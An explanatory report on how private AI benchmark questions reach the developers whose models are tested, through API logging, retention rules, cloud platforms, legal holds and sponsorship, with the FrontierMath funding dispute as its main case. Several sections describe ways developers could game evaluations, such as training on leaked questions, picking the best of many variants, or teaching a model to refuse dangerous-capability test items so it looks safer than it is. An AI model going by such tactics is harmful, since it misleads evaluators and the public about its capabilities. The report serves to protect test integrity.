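# Exposure of private AI test questions to the developers whose models are tested

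## What a developer can see when outsiders test its model

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with an answer key, that a tester gives a model to measure what it can do. Many benchmarks are public, and anyone can download them. Developers train large language models on text from much of the internet, so a public benchmark's questions can end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. A model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the skill they are meant to test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a small case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

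For this reason, some outside evaluators (people or organisations that test a model and do not work for its developer) keep their questions private. Exam boards do the same, and it works tolerably well because a candidate remembers only part of the exam and rarely spreads it. Keeping questions private is harder with AI models because outsiders usually reach a commercial model through an API, an interface for sending prompts to a model that runs on servers the developer or its cloud partner controls. As Truong and colleagues point out, each API call has to carry the full text of the question, so someone could log it, store it or train on it each time.

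An evaluator can avoid this when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights) and run it on their own hardware. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves because they are valuable and sometimes dangerous. Google DeepMind (2026) described the resulting trade-off from the developer's side, where either the evaluators hand over their prompts or the developer hands over its weights. The evaluators nearly always hand over their prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, a paper by a team from Google, the privacy-software group OpenMined and several testing bodies, know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in readable form to keep a benchmark secret. The secure enclave they propose, which hides each side's material from the other, is still new. *Ensuring mutual privacy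 is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a review of current and proposed methods for testing closed models, concludes that those methods rarely account for the evaluator's privacy.

### The path of one question

An unpublished multiple-choice question in chemistry, for example, starts in a file on the evaluator's computer, next to its reference answer. A script adds instructions to the question, such as a request to reply with one letter, and sends it over an encrypted connection. Until then, only the evaluator's staff can read it. Encryption protects the question from eavesdroppers in transit, but the model's owner receives it in plain text. A subcontractor may handle it too. OpenAI relies on the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its US and European regional addresses.

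If the evaluator uses the model through a cloud platform, the cloud company may also be able to read the test questions. Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days when its cloud customers use certain models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Both Google and the model's developer then use automated tools to check those logs for abuse.

The model produces its answer on the developer's servers, where automated safety classifiers scan the exchange for signs of misuse. For most questions, no person is involved. The answer goes back to the evaluator's script, usually within seconds.

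A copy of the test questions stays with the developer after the model answers them. By default, OpenAI stores API prompts, responses and the classifiers' verdicts in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. For the Gemini API, the period is 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Anthropic commits in *How long do you store my organization's data?* to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Since June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it has required 30 days of storage for its most capable models on every platform. By default, this requirement overrides zero data retention, an agreement that the developer will store nothing after answering. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed Claude Fable 5.2, the newest model on the list that is open to all customers.

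The way an evaluator sends the questions also affects what the developer keeps and for how long. OpenAI keeps uploaded files, batch jobs and tests run on its own evaluation service until the customer deletes them. Uploading the entire test as one file therefore leaves a more orderly copy, kept for longer, than sending the questions one at a time.

Developers let some people read the stored copy. OpenAI limits access to employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance, and to specialised outside contractors, according to its privacy page for business customers, which the archive service ConductAtlas captured in July 2026. Google allows authorised employees to read material that its filters have flagged. Anthropic bars its staff from reading stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process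 that records every access.

A flag also changes how long the developer keeps the copy. Anthropic keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the two-year rule can apply even to customers with a zero-retention agreement. Our chemistry question will probably go unflagged if it concerns ordinary solvents, but a question about nerve agents, written to test whether a model could help a poisoner, is the kind of text the classifiers are meant to catch. The questions whose secrecy matters most are therefore also the most likely to be kept for a long time and read by a person.

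Deletion removes only the developer's own copy of a question. If the model searched the web or called an outside tool while answering, it may have sent fragments of the question to other companies, whose retention rules differ. Everything in the last few paragraphs relies on the companies' descriptions of their own systems, which an ordinary API customer cannot check.

### What the traffic gives away

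*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from Microsoft Research India for private benchmarking, uses a notation that shows what the evaluator must share. A test consists of inputs x₁ to xₜ and labels (reference answers) l₁ to lₜ. The model M with weights w turns each input xᵢ into an output M(w, xᵢ). The evaluator records zᵢ = 1 if that output matches lᵢ and zᵢ = 0 if it does not, and the accuracy is the sum of the zᵢ divided by t. The developer necessarily receives xᵢ and produces M(w, xᵢ), but the evaluator can keep the labels, the marks and the accuracy to itself if it does the marking.

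Evaluators do sometimes reveal the labels, however. Some include a few solved examples from the test in the prompt to show the model what they want. Others use a commercial model to mark answers, which means sending it the reference answer along with the answer being marked. Uploading the test to a developer's evaluation service can also reveal the labels.

Withholding the labels is worth doing, but a developer with the questions can often work out the answers by asking an expert or a stronger model, then mark the logged outputs and reconstruct the score. Working out the answers is harder for research-level problems than for school chemistry. Training on questions alone may also help a model. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Shi and Lipani in which further training on text from the test's domain, combined with instructions, raised performance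 although the model never saw the correct labels.

The traffic can also reveal that a test is under way. An account in the name of a known testing organisation is a strong hint, and so are several thousand prompts in one format with the same closing instruction. A developer that recognises the account can keep its prompts out of every training set. It could also study them, or serve the evaluator a different version of the model, since an API customer cannot verify which program is running. A developer can recognise test prompts much less reliably from the text alone. Balloccu and colleagues argue that even a well-meaning company would struggle to find benchmark questions among its users' data, because testers surround them with instructions, shorten them or deliberately alter them. Testing under an anonymous account therefore makes it harder for a developer to misuse the prompts deliberately,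 but it also makes the developer more likely to train on them by accident.

### How exposure spoils a result

Most crudely, a developer could deliberately train its model on the questions. It needs the questions and, ideally, the answers, and nothing technical prevents this once it has received the prompts. Rajore and colleagues note that an evaluator who uses the API has to trust the model's publisher not to do this.

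A developer can train on a private test by accident if the test questions are logged with other user conversations and someone later draws training text from those logs. Trask and colleagues doubt that contracts and no-logging systems can fully rule this out, since such systems can fail without anyone noticing. When several teams share a private test set, any one of them can also expose it for the rest. Reiter (2024), in *Data contamination worries*, imagines two researchers, one scrupulous and the other sloppy, who use the same test on the same model. If the sloppy one puts the questions online or reveals them to the model through prompts, the scrupulous one's results suffer as well.

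A developer can also spoil a score without training on a single question, by using the test to choose between versions of its model. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and others (2025), who found that one leading developer had tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on models' answers, and had then published the top scorer. Some of the winner's lead is luck. Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and that each has an independent 50% chance of getting any of 500 questions right. Their scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and the best score will be about 4.5 points too high on average. Real variants are neither equally good nor independent, so the actual figure will vary. The developer in this example has seen only scores, so an evaluator may want to withhold those too. Tuning, in which a developer adjusts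 the model's settings or instructions and keeps whatever raises the score, works in the same way with smaller steps.

The developer may also read the items that its model failed and fix those specific failures, perhaps by adding a handful of training examples or a filter that blocks a certain request. This is often welcome, since people run safety tests partly to get faults fixed, but it makes the test a less reliable measure. Two hundred questions about a subject are useful because they represent thousands that nobody wrote down. After a repair aimed at those two hundred, the model's results on them no longer show how it would handle the others.

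### Which way the error runs

It is reasonable to discount a model's score on a mathematics or coding test that has leaked to its developer. Training on the questions, choosing among model variants and patching failures all raise the score, making the model look more able than it is.

On dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, a leak can make the model look less capable than it is. Imagine a test made of 200 requests for help with making toxins, scored by how many useful answers the model gives. A developer that has the requests can train the model to refuse them and close variants, and the score falls towards zero. The knowledge may still be in the weights, and a user may be able to draw it out by rewording a request or finding a way round the refusals. A reader who lowers the score further to correct for the leak makes the error worse.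 On a benchmark that counts safe replies, the same training raises the score and gives the same false reassurance. Trask and colleagues used private prompts of a kind open to this problem in their enclave trial. One set came from the safety benchmark AILuminate, and the other, from Singapore's AI safety institute, tried to draw harmful content out of the model.

A dangerous-capability test can also overstate the danger, because a model will look more dangerous than it is if the questions get into its training data with correct answers. A developer has little reason to arrange this deliberately, but it can happen by accident. A place at the top of a leaderboard brings attention and investment, as Truong and colleagues note, and a bad safety grade can bring penalties, so deliberate misuse would probably raise ability scores and lower danger scores. The direction of the error from an accidental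 leak depends on what the training text contained, which an outsider seldom knows.

### The 2024 survey of leaked benchmarks

*Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, by Balloccu and colleagues at Charles University in Prague, is the best-known attempt to count exposures. It examined how academics had tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from late November 2022 to early October 2023. The team searched paper databases and conference proceedings, found 255 papers, and judged 212 of them relevant. For each relevant paper, they worked out how the academics had accessed the model. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website but not on data from the API, so the survey counted website use as a leak and API use as safe. Users could opt out of training, but the survey found no sign that any of the academics had.

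Researchers used the website in 90 (42%) of the 212 relevant papers. Together they gave OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, including more than 95% of the material in just over half of those datasets. In several papers they also sent the reference answers, which Balloccu and colleagues regard as the worst case. Some of the datasets were the researchers' own and had never been published, so OpenAI may have been the only other organisation to hold them.

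These totals are estimates. When a paper did not mention sampling, the survey counted the whole dataset as sent, which probably inflates the number of samples. The count is also lowered by the omission of unpublished experiments and by the decision to count only the largest part when several papers used parts of the same dataset. The survey also treated every API call as safe, although OpenAI's terms permitted training on API data too until March 1, 2023.

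The survey establishes that a large part of a research field gave OpenAI test material under terms that allowed it to train on that material, often to save money and apparently without much thought. It does not establish that OpenAI did so. Balloccu and colleagues read papers and a data policy, but they had no access to the training data and left the effect on scores to future work. They cite a finding by Aiyappa and others that ChatGPT improved, after updates, on benchmarks it had already been given. That fits their suspicion, but updates also improve models for ordinary reasons. Reiter's comment on the survey likewise distinguishes how often data leaks from how often a leak compromises an experiment. Many of the datasets were also already public, so the models could have absorbed them from the web anyway.

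Terms for API data have changed since then. Training on API data without permission is no longer the default at the large developers. OpenAI stopped doing so on March 1, 2023, except for customers who opt in. Anthropic promises never to train on retained data without express permission, and Google uses content from the free tier of its Gemini API, but not the paid tier, to improve its products. However, storage of data for safety monitoring has grown for the strongest models, and companies now offer free usage or discounts for the permission they used to assume. Under OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, customers who share their evaluations get up to seven free runs a week, and some who share their ordinary traffic get free daily usage. Google's *Data logging and sharing* offers a discount of up to 50% on several models in exchange for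 use of the customer's data. A research group that chose the free website in 2023 because it had no budget would find these offers tempting for the same reason. Accepting one would expose its test more thoroughly than using the website did, this time with the group's explicit consent.

People who run tests still disagree about whether an ordinary paid API call should count as a leak. The survey did not count it as one. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025), a position paper in favour of contests with constantly renewed tasks, argues that a test has leaked as soon as anyone sends its data to a model. This strict view is correct about whether the developer could have the test, whatever the privacy terms. It goes too far as a claim about contamination, because the model learns nothing from a logged prompt that the company deletes after 30 days. Scale AI, which ranks models on private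 questions, uses a rule between the two. By default, a model qualifies for its leaderboards only if none of the developer's models has been prompted with those questions before. When Scale makes an exception for a major launch, it greys out the result and notes the risk that the developer had already seen the questions in its API logs.

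## Settling who pays for, owns and may see the questions

A developer that has paid for a private test may hold the questions before its model is tested. Hard questions are expensive to write, and AI companies have the money and a use for them, so an evaluator may have to negotiate with a firm whose models it will test. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the problems, owned them and could read most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only after OpenAI announced a record score.

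### How the arrangement came out

In 2024, OpenAI commissioned Epoch to write 300 advanced problems. Epoch recruited more than 60 mathematicians and paid them roughly $300 to $1,000 a problem, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or work on them in online editors, to prevent leaks. According to a LessWrong post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them believed only Epoch would use their work.

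Epoch released its paper on the benchmark on November 7, 2024, without mentioning OpenAI. No model at the time could solve more than about 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2%. The same day, in a fifth version of the paper, Epoch added a sentence thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark, without explaining that OpenAI had the problems and solutions.

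In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that the company had not kept contributors informed. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material and that Epoch had a holdout set OpenAI had not seen. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, then wrote that the team was still developing the holdout set.

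Epoch set out the terms later that month in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. They gave the parties very different positions:

| | OpenAI | Epoch AI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Owns all the commissioned problems, including the 50 in the holdout set | Owns none of them | Own none of them |
| Problem statements | Receives all of them | Has all of them | Receive a problem only when Epoch tests their model on it |
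| Solutions | Receives all except those to the 50 holdout problems | Has all of them | Receive none |
| Testing | Can test its own models whenever it likes | Can test any model and publish the result | Depend on Epoch to run the test |
| Sharing | Can permit or refuse it | Needs OpenAI's written permission | Have no say |

By the time Epoch described the holdout set in full, it offered less protection than before. Besiroglu had said that OpenAI had not seen the set and, in December, that it was independently funded. Under the clarification's terms, OpenAI would own the 50 problems and receive their statements, and Epoch would withhold only the solutions. The promise not to train was still only verbal, as far as outsiders knew, and Epoch did not mention it in the clarification.

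Epoch also gave two accounts of what it could have told the mathematicians. Besiroglu first wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. He added that Epoch had told some contributors, but not systematically, that an AI lab was paying, and had not named the lab. In the clarification, Epoch said the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It had needed permission only to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It requested that permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 launch.

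Both accounts can be true if Epoch was free to mention an AI company but not to name OpenAI, but they leave different impressions. Anyone who read only the first would conclude that Epoch had no choice, whereas the second implies that it could have told every contributor an AI company was paying and, either deliberately or through poor organisation, did not. Epoch has not explained in either account whether it could have told contributors, in confidence, that the sponsor would receive their solutions. That fact was probably more important to a mathematician deciding whether to take part.

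### The case for each side

The contributors' complaint is more about consent than cheating. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* argues that some might have refused to take part if they had known about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access, especially those who worry about AI safety. They may have expected a hard mathematics test to warn the world about powerful models, but a developer that can use the test whenever it likes can also use it to build such models sooner. Lionel Levine, a mathematician who contributed, guessed early on that OpenAI was the sponsor and drafted an email withdrawing from the project, but never sent it and was later glad to have stayed. Since Levine came close to leaving on a guess, it is easy to believe that others would have declined if they had been told. Some critics added that people will work for less when they think they are helping a nonprofit.

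The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had told the journal *Science* that it would be "game over for mathematicians" if AI got anywhere on the dataset. In Ericson and Rute's *Open open benchmarks* (2025), a discussion thread among users of the proof-checking language Lean, he said he felt tricked into the remark and called the affair a publicity stunt. About a quarter of the problems turned out to be at the level of undergraduate work or olympiads, contests for gifted school pupils. Because the problems were secret, the public had relied on experts' quotes to judge how hard they were.

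Epoch's defence begins with cost. It had approached several potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. An outsider roughly estimated the cost at $400,000 to $2 million, based on Epoch's job advertisements and payments per problem. Epoch also argued that industry sponsors make a benchmark more influential, and that a client normally owns the work it commissions. A commenter on the LessWrong essay added, in Epoch's favour, that an outside group may lack the money and engineering to get the best out of a model, and so has a reason to want developers to run the test themselves. These arguments explain why Epoch might take the money and even hand over the problems, but they did not require keeping the sponsor's name from the contributors, and Epoch did not argue that they did.

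Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, responded on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. He said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had frozen the training data, and looked at o3's results only after it had picked the version it would announce. If that is right, OpenAI could not have trained either model on the problems or picked the version of o3 that did best on them. The account is plausible because Epoch had little to hand over before the autumn of 2024. But outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the order of events, and the statement doesn't cover the models OpenAI built after o1 and o3, when it already had the problems.

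The critics' main point is about those later models. Machine-learning research involves trying many changes and keeping the ones that help, so a good test is useful even to a company that never trains on it. The LessWrong essay gives the example of a process reward model, which marks each step of another model's reasoning. A company could train its process reward model on other data, then use FrontierMath's solutions to check whether the marks were right. It could also run the test on dozens of small experimental models to see which design reasons best. Neither use would break a promise not to train on the test. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, another LessWrong essay, a FrontierMath contributor considered it likely that OpenAI was at least indirectly "hill-climbing", or making changes to raise the score, but offered no direct evidence.

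One commenter doubted that the advantage was large, because OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems for checking, or hire mathematicians to write new ones, and lose only a little time. The LessWrong essayist agreed about the time but thought that problems taken from a company's own training data would work less well. Both can be right. A rich company could buy an equivalent test, so owning FrontierMath may have done little to speed up its research. But the FrontierMath score still becomes less informative if the company uses that particular test to guide its research.

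Jason Rute, an AI researcher who acknowledged a conflict of interest, thought people were being too hard on Epoch. Rute argued that mathematicians had trusted OpenAI and Google for years not to train directly on public tests, so early access to a private one should not destroy that trust. The comparison works well for concerns about training but less well for fairness between companies, because every developer can practise on a public test, while only OpenAI could practise on this one.

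The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that withholding the solutions to the 50 holdout problems achieves little, because if Epoch can find mathematicians to solve them, OpenAI can pay others to do the same. The expense would be modest, at most a few months of one person's time, since Epoch estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest ones several days. Withholding the solutions does prevent OpenAI from accidentally training on a file of answers, and it makes cheating take deliberate effort, but it does not stop a company determined to get the answers.

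Romer also rejected Glazer's view that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its score. Romer argued that a scientist caught lying loses a career, but a company racing for a market may need people to believe it for only a few months. Romer offered this as a reason for distrust and had no evidence that OpenAI had lied. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently, which was only partly right. Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and published a score far below OpenAI's, but it mostly used problems that OpenAI already had.

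### Why OpenAI's scores and Epoch's differ

In Epoch's April test, o3 scored about 10%, compared with the 25% that OpenAI had announced in December. OpenAI reported that the smaller o3-mini solved 32% of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool, while Epoch measured 11%. Differences in the tests are the better explanation for these gaps, although some people, after the dispute over funding, saw them as proof that OpenAI had inflated its results.

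Epoch AI explained in the notes to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI might have used a November 2024 set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch's own results came from a set of 290. If the 180 are all among the 290, and o3-mini solved 58 of them (32%) but none of the other 110, it would score 20% on the larger set. Even on this extreme assumption, the change of problems would account for only a little over half of the drop from 32% to 11%.

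The rest could come from the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and sets how long it may work. Epoch suspected that OpenAI had used a more powerful scaffold and more computing power per problem. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer described o3-mini's reasoning in the high-scoring run as extremely long, with the model challenging its own steps, correcting mistakes and backtracking until it reached a confident answer. Epoch's test allowed less reasoning, with a limit of about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per problem. Epoch raised the limit tenfold, to a million, in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out.

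The o3 model had also changed. Crouse (2025) noted in *OpenAI’s o3* that OpenAI's December score came from a prerelease version. OpenAI described the released version as "tuned for speed", according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher performance from o3-mini either. A customer who read "25%" in December and bought access in April therefore got a weaker model, which is a fair complaint about marketing whether or not any test problems had leaked.

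Contamination would not naturally produce such a gap anyway. If o3-mini had memorised the answers, it would have recalled them in Epoch's test too, without needing a long chain of reasoning. Epoch's low score is thus weak evidence against simple memorisation. It does not rule out a subtler benefit, such as familiarity with the methods that FrontierMath problems require, which might show only when a model has time to use it. Testing for that would require comparing the same model, under the same settings, on problems with and without solutions available to OpenAI.

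### Taking a developer's money on other terms

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests models on puzzles called ARC-AGI, also takes money from AI companies, but as donations rather than as payment for an order like OpenAI's. Its *Official Testing Policy* gives sponsors no privileged access to unpublished puzzles, no early look at future designs and no influence over what the foundation tests or how. The foundation publishes a list of its donors and discloses gifts of API credits and computing power as well as cash. Developers still receive one set of unpublished puzzles through their APIs when the foundation tests their models, whether or not they have donated.

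The rules also require board members and staff to disclose any shares in a company whose models the foundation tests, and any advisory role or past or pending job there. Anyone with such an interest takes no part in decisions about testing that company or publishing its results. Including pending jobs is useful because an AI company might want to hire an evaluator's staff. Three outside academics review the policy and the methods, but not each result.

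A sponsor cannot ask ARC Prize to edit, delay or withhold a score. The foundation publishes scores for public models within 30 days of finishing the test, and scores for unreleased models no later than 30 days after release. No deadline would apply if a developer had a model tested, disliked the score and never released that version. The foundation reduces this risk by telling developers not to expect repeated rounds of testing and feedback. It would reduce the risk further by also publishing how many unreleased versions it had tested for each company.

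A 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, shows why such a count would help. The dispute was about access to testing, not ownership of questions. Singh and others, who had counted the 27 private variants, also argued that makers of proprietary models such as OpenAI and Google collected far more data from the site than others. Meta had used a version of Llama 4 on the site that was tuned for conversation and differed slightly from the one it released. Chatbot Arena replied that it had helped many developers with testing before release, not only Meta. That reply answers a charge of favouritism towards one company but does not disclose how many attempts preceded a published score.

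A developer can also pay for a single test without acquiring the questions. Elon Musk's company xAI paid Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model on FrontierMath in July 2025 and supplied computing credits. Epoch did not sign a non-disclosure agreement and committed to publishing whatever it found. Grok 4 scored 2% on the hardest problems, known as Tier 4, partly because 8 of the 48 attempts had connection errors, which Epoch generally marked as wrong. An unflattering result like this is useful evidence that a developer's money did not influence the test, though one such result does not prove that money never matters.

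Epoch kept its arrangement with OpenAI for the original benchmark and extended it to the harder Tier 4 problems, which OpenAI also commissioned. Scientific American reported that contributors to Tier 4 could communicate only through the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and learn the problems. This rule did not affect the copy that went to OpenAI as the client. Epoch offered $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. By then it had promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they took part, so it no longer had to hide the sponsor from them.

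The disclosures have improved since 2024, though they vary in detail. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the project's main page, says only that OpenAI supports the project, which a reader could easily take to mean an unconditional donation. The results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, adds that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

Restricting access also makes errors harder to catch, a problem that has little to do with OpenAI's conduct. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12. Openness alone would not have caught everything, since one of the few public examples contained a nonsensical formula for about four months before a reader reported it. But errors are less likely to be found when few people may read a test, and less likely still when the evaluator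 needs a sponsor's permission to show it to outside checkers.

Epoch changed the terms for its next benchmark, a collection of unsolved problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch alone owns the collection, which it launched in July 2026. Because the problems are unsolved, there are no known answers to leak. Epoch sells any company access to the verifiers, programs that check whether a proposed solution works. At the launch, OpenAI was the only buyer. A company with the verifiers can check its model's attempts as often as it likes, while a company without them has to send solutions to Epoch. Access gives the buyer an advantage in solving a problem first, but it cannot make a wrong solution correct, so the purchase compromises the result much less than it could on a test with a secret answer key.

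Some mathematicians have tried to avoid company money. The roughly eleven researchers behind First Proof had no ties to AI companies, according to The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026). Each contributed a question from unpublished research, and they kept the solutions encrypted online until the deadline. One of them, Mohammed Abouzaid, had turned down an earlier invitation because he wanted a broader, independent and public effort. The first round had no funding or formal grading, as Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* recounts, and AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems. The organisers struggled to check some of the solutions and often could not tell how much a company's own mathematicians had helped. For the second round they registered a nonprofit and, as Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving,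 mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported, demanded access and transparency from any company that wanted to take part. A test of several hundred questions, with paid authors and checkers, would need a funder.

### What to put in the contract

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before it accepts the money, and it should settle ownership first because many other terms depend on it. If the contract treats the questions as ordinary commissioned work, the developer will own them and can use them in any way it has not promised to avoid. The evaluator should keep ownership and give the sponsor a limited licence. If the sponsor insists on owning the questions, the evaluator needs a permanent right to use them, correct them, show them to outside checkers and eventually publish them. The FrontierMath contributor who suspected hill-climbing also presumed that OpenAI's exclusive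 deal prevented Epoch from publishing problems once every leading model could solve them. Publishing them would have let the public see what the scores had meant.

The clause on access should list problem statements, final answers, worked solutions and question-by-question scores separately. When Besiroglu acknowledged that OpenAI had "solutions", a reader asked whether that meant full mathematical arguments or only final answers. Epoch AI used the same word in its clarification without defining it. The difference matters because a company can use full arguments to check a model's reasoning step by step. If the evaluator plans a holdout set, it should finish the set before the sponsor receives anything, fund it from a source other than the sponsor, and withhold the statements as well as the solutions. The evaluator should not describe the set as a safeguard until the set exists.

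Permitted uses need more than a ban on training. The written terms should cover each of these:

- training on the questions or solutions, or on new problems derived from them
- checking reward models or other training tools against them
- comparing experimental models, or choosing which version to release
- measuring a finished model, with a limit on the number of runs

Critics urged Epoch to get OpenAI's verbal promise in writing. One FrontierMath contributor was not much reassured by the idea, since outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept its word, and companies often train on data without noticing. Another commenter replied that a signed promise would at least increase the legal risk if a whistleblower later exposed a breach. That seems right. The evaluator can also make the promise easier to check by controlling when the developer gets the files. McAleese's defence of o3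 depended on when OpenAI downloaded the problems and looked at the scores. An evaluator could write the same order of events into the contract and withhold the files until the developer has named the version it intends to announce. This would protect only the test of that version, so the developer would also have to delete the files afterwards or accept that they no longer provide a clean test of its next model.

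Before they write a question, contributors should learn the sponsor's name, what it will receive and how it may use that material. If the sponsor wants its name kept secret for a while, contributors can sign a confidentiality agreement, as they already do for the questions. The evaluator should publish the same facts in the first paper and beside every score. It should refuse any clause that makes disclosure depend on the sponsor's later permission. Epoch asked OpenAI for that permission before its November announcement but had to publish without it, so OpenAI controlled when readers learned of its role.

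A contract that lets the evaluator test the sponsor's rivals should state that sending prompts for a test does not count as sharing the problems. Epoch could test any model but could not share the problems with other parties, and testing a closed model means sending the problems to its developer. If a rival's model is open-weight, the evaluator can sometimes avoid the rival's servers, as Epoch did when it ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through the hosting company Fireworks for data security. The sponsor should not be able to choose which rivals the evaluator tests or see their scores early.

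The evaluator also needs the right to publish every result without the sponsor's approval, including results that contradict the sponsor's own. It is reasonable to give the developer a short, fixed period to point out technical errors. That period should start when the test ends, even if the developer decides not to release the model. The evaluator should also be free to report the settings, the exact set of questions and the number of versions it tried. If OpenAI and Epoch had both published those details with their first o3 scores, readers would have known from the start that the 25% and 10% scores did not measure the same thing.

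## Agreeing what the developer may log, keep and use

An evaluator can negotiate clauses like these with a sponsor. The other developers whose models it tests receive the questions as ordinary API traffic, under their standard data terms and any exceptions the evaluator has obtained. Those terms can include three separate promises, which people often treat as one: that the developer will not train on the prompts, store them, or let its staff read them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it promised not to train on business customers' prompts and restricted which employees could read them, but it insisted on storing them for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation then refused to send the model its unpublished puzzles.

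### What each promise covers

The promise not to train on the questions is the easiest to get, since the large developers now promise paying API customers by default that they won't train on their data. This may not stop employees from studying the questions or running them on experimental models. It may also allow the developer to train the small classifiers that look for misuse, so an evaluator should ask about those specifically. An evaluator cannot verify any of this directly, because developers of closed models don't show outsiders their training data.

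Zero data retention goes further, because a developer that keeps no copy of the questions cannot later train on them, lose them to a hacker or give them to a court. But automated safety systems still examine each question as it passes through, and some content may still be kept. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it keeps flagged images for staff to review, even for zero-retention customers. That exception will not affect a mathematics test, but Anthropic's two-year rule for flagged content is a bigger problem for anyone testing dangerous capabilities.

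The word "data" may also cover less than a customer expects. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises buyers to ask whether a provider keeps logs, metadata, telemetry (automatic reports on how a system is running) and safety signals. A developer could use an account name and a count of requests to learn when a known evaluator had tested its model and how many times, though not to reconstruct a puzzle.

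If the evaluator reaches the model through a cloud platform, it has to check the platform's settings as well as the developer's. Anthropic says that data from Claude customers on Amazon Bedrock stays with Amazon, and data from Google's Agent Platform stays with Google. On Anthropic's own platform, customers set retention separately for each workspace, and on Microsoft's they set it for each subscription. One organisation can therefore have zero retention in one workspace and 30 days in another, and an employee who uses the wrong API key will send the whole test under the wrong terms. An evaluator can easily check the retention setting but cannot check whether the servers apply it.

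The promise about staff access is a little easier to verify. Reviewers cannot alter or suppress Anthropic's log of their access to stored conversations, and eligible organisations can ask for their own audit logs. Because Anthropic produces these records itself, they are more useful for detecting a snooping employee than for detecting dishonesty by the company. The promise also covers only access by people. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a company's software may still be able to read prompts that its employees cannot see.

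Storing the test questions usually creates a greater risk of contamination than reading them, because a stored copy of the whole test could end up in a training set without anyone having read it.

### When a court orders a company to keep its logs

A developer can delete data on schedule only if the law allows it. In 2025, a court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI imposed a legal hold, an order to preserve chat logs that the company would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data.

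The exemption that OpenAI described therefore depended on OpenAI having stored no data. Paying for API access would not be enough by itself, because OpenAI stores ordinary API prompts for up to 30 days and a court can order it to keep them longer. An evaluator with ordinary API access could find that its questions were still stored after the 30 days.

A legal hold makes the developer keep logs for longer, which leaves more time for a mistake or a break-in to expose them. The logs may also become evidence in a dispute that has nothing to do with the evaluator. The hold does not give the developer permission to train on them. No contract can rule out a legal hold, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to keep what the law requires. An evaluator can ask the developer to report any order that covers the evaluator's prompts, where the law permits, so that the evaluator knows which questions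 to stop relying on.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

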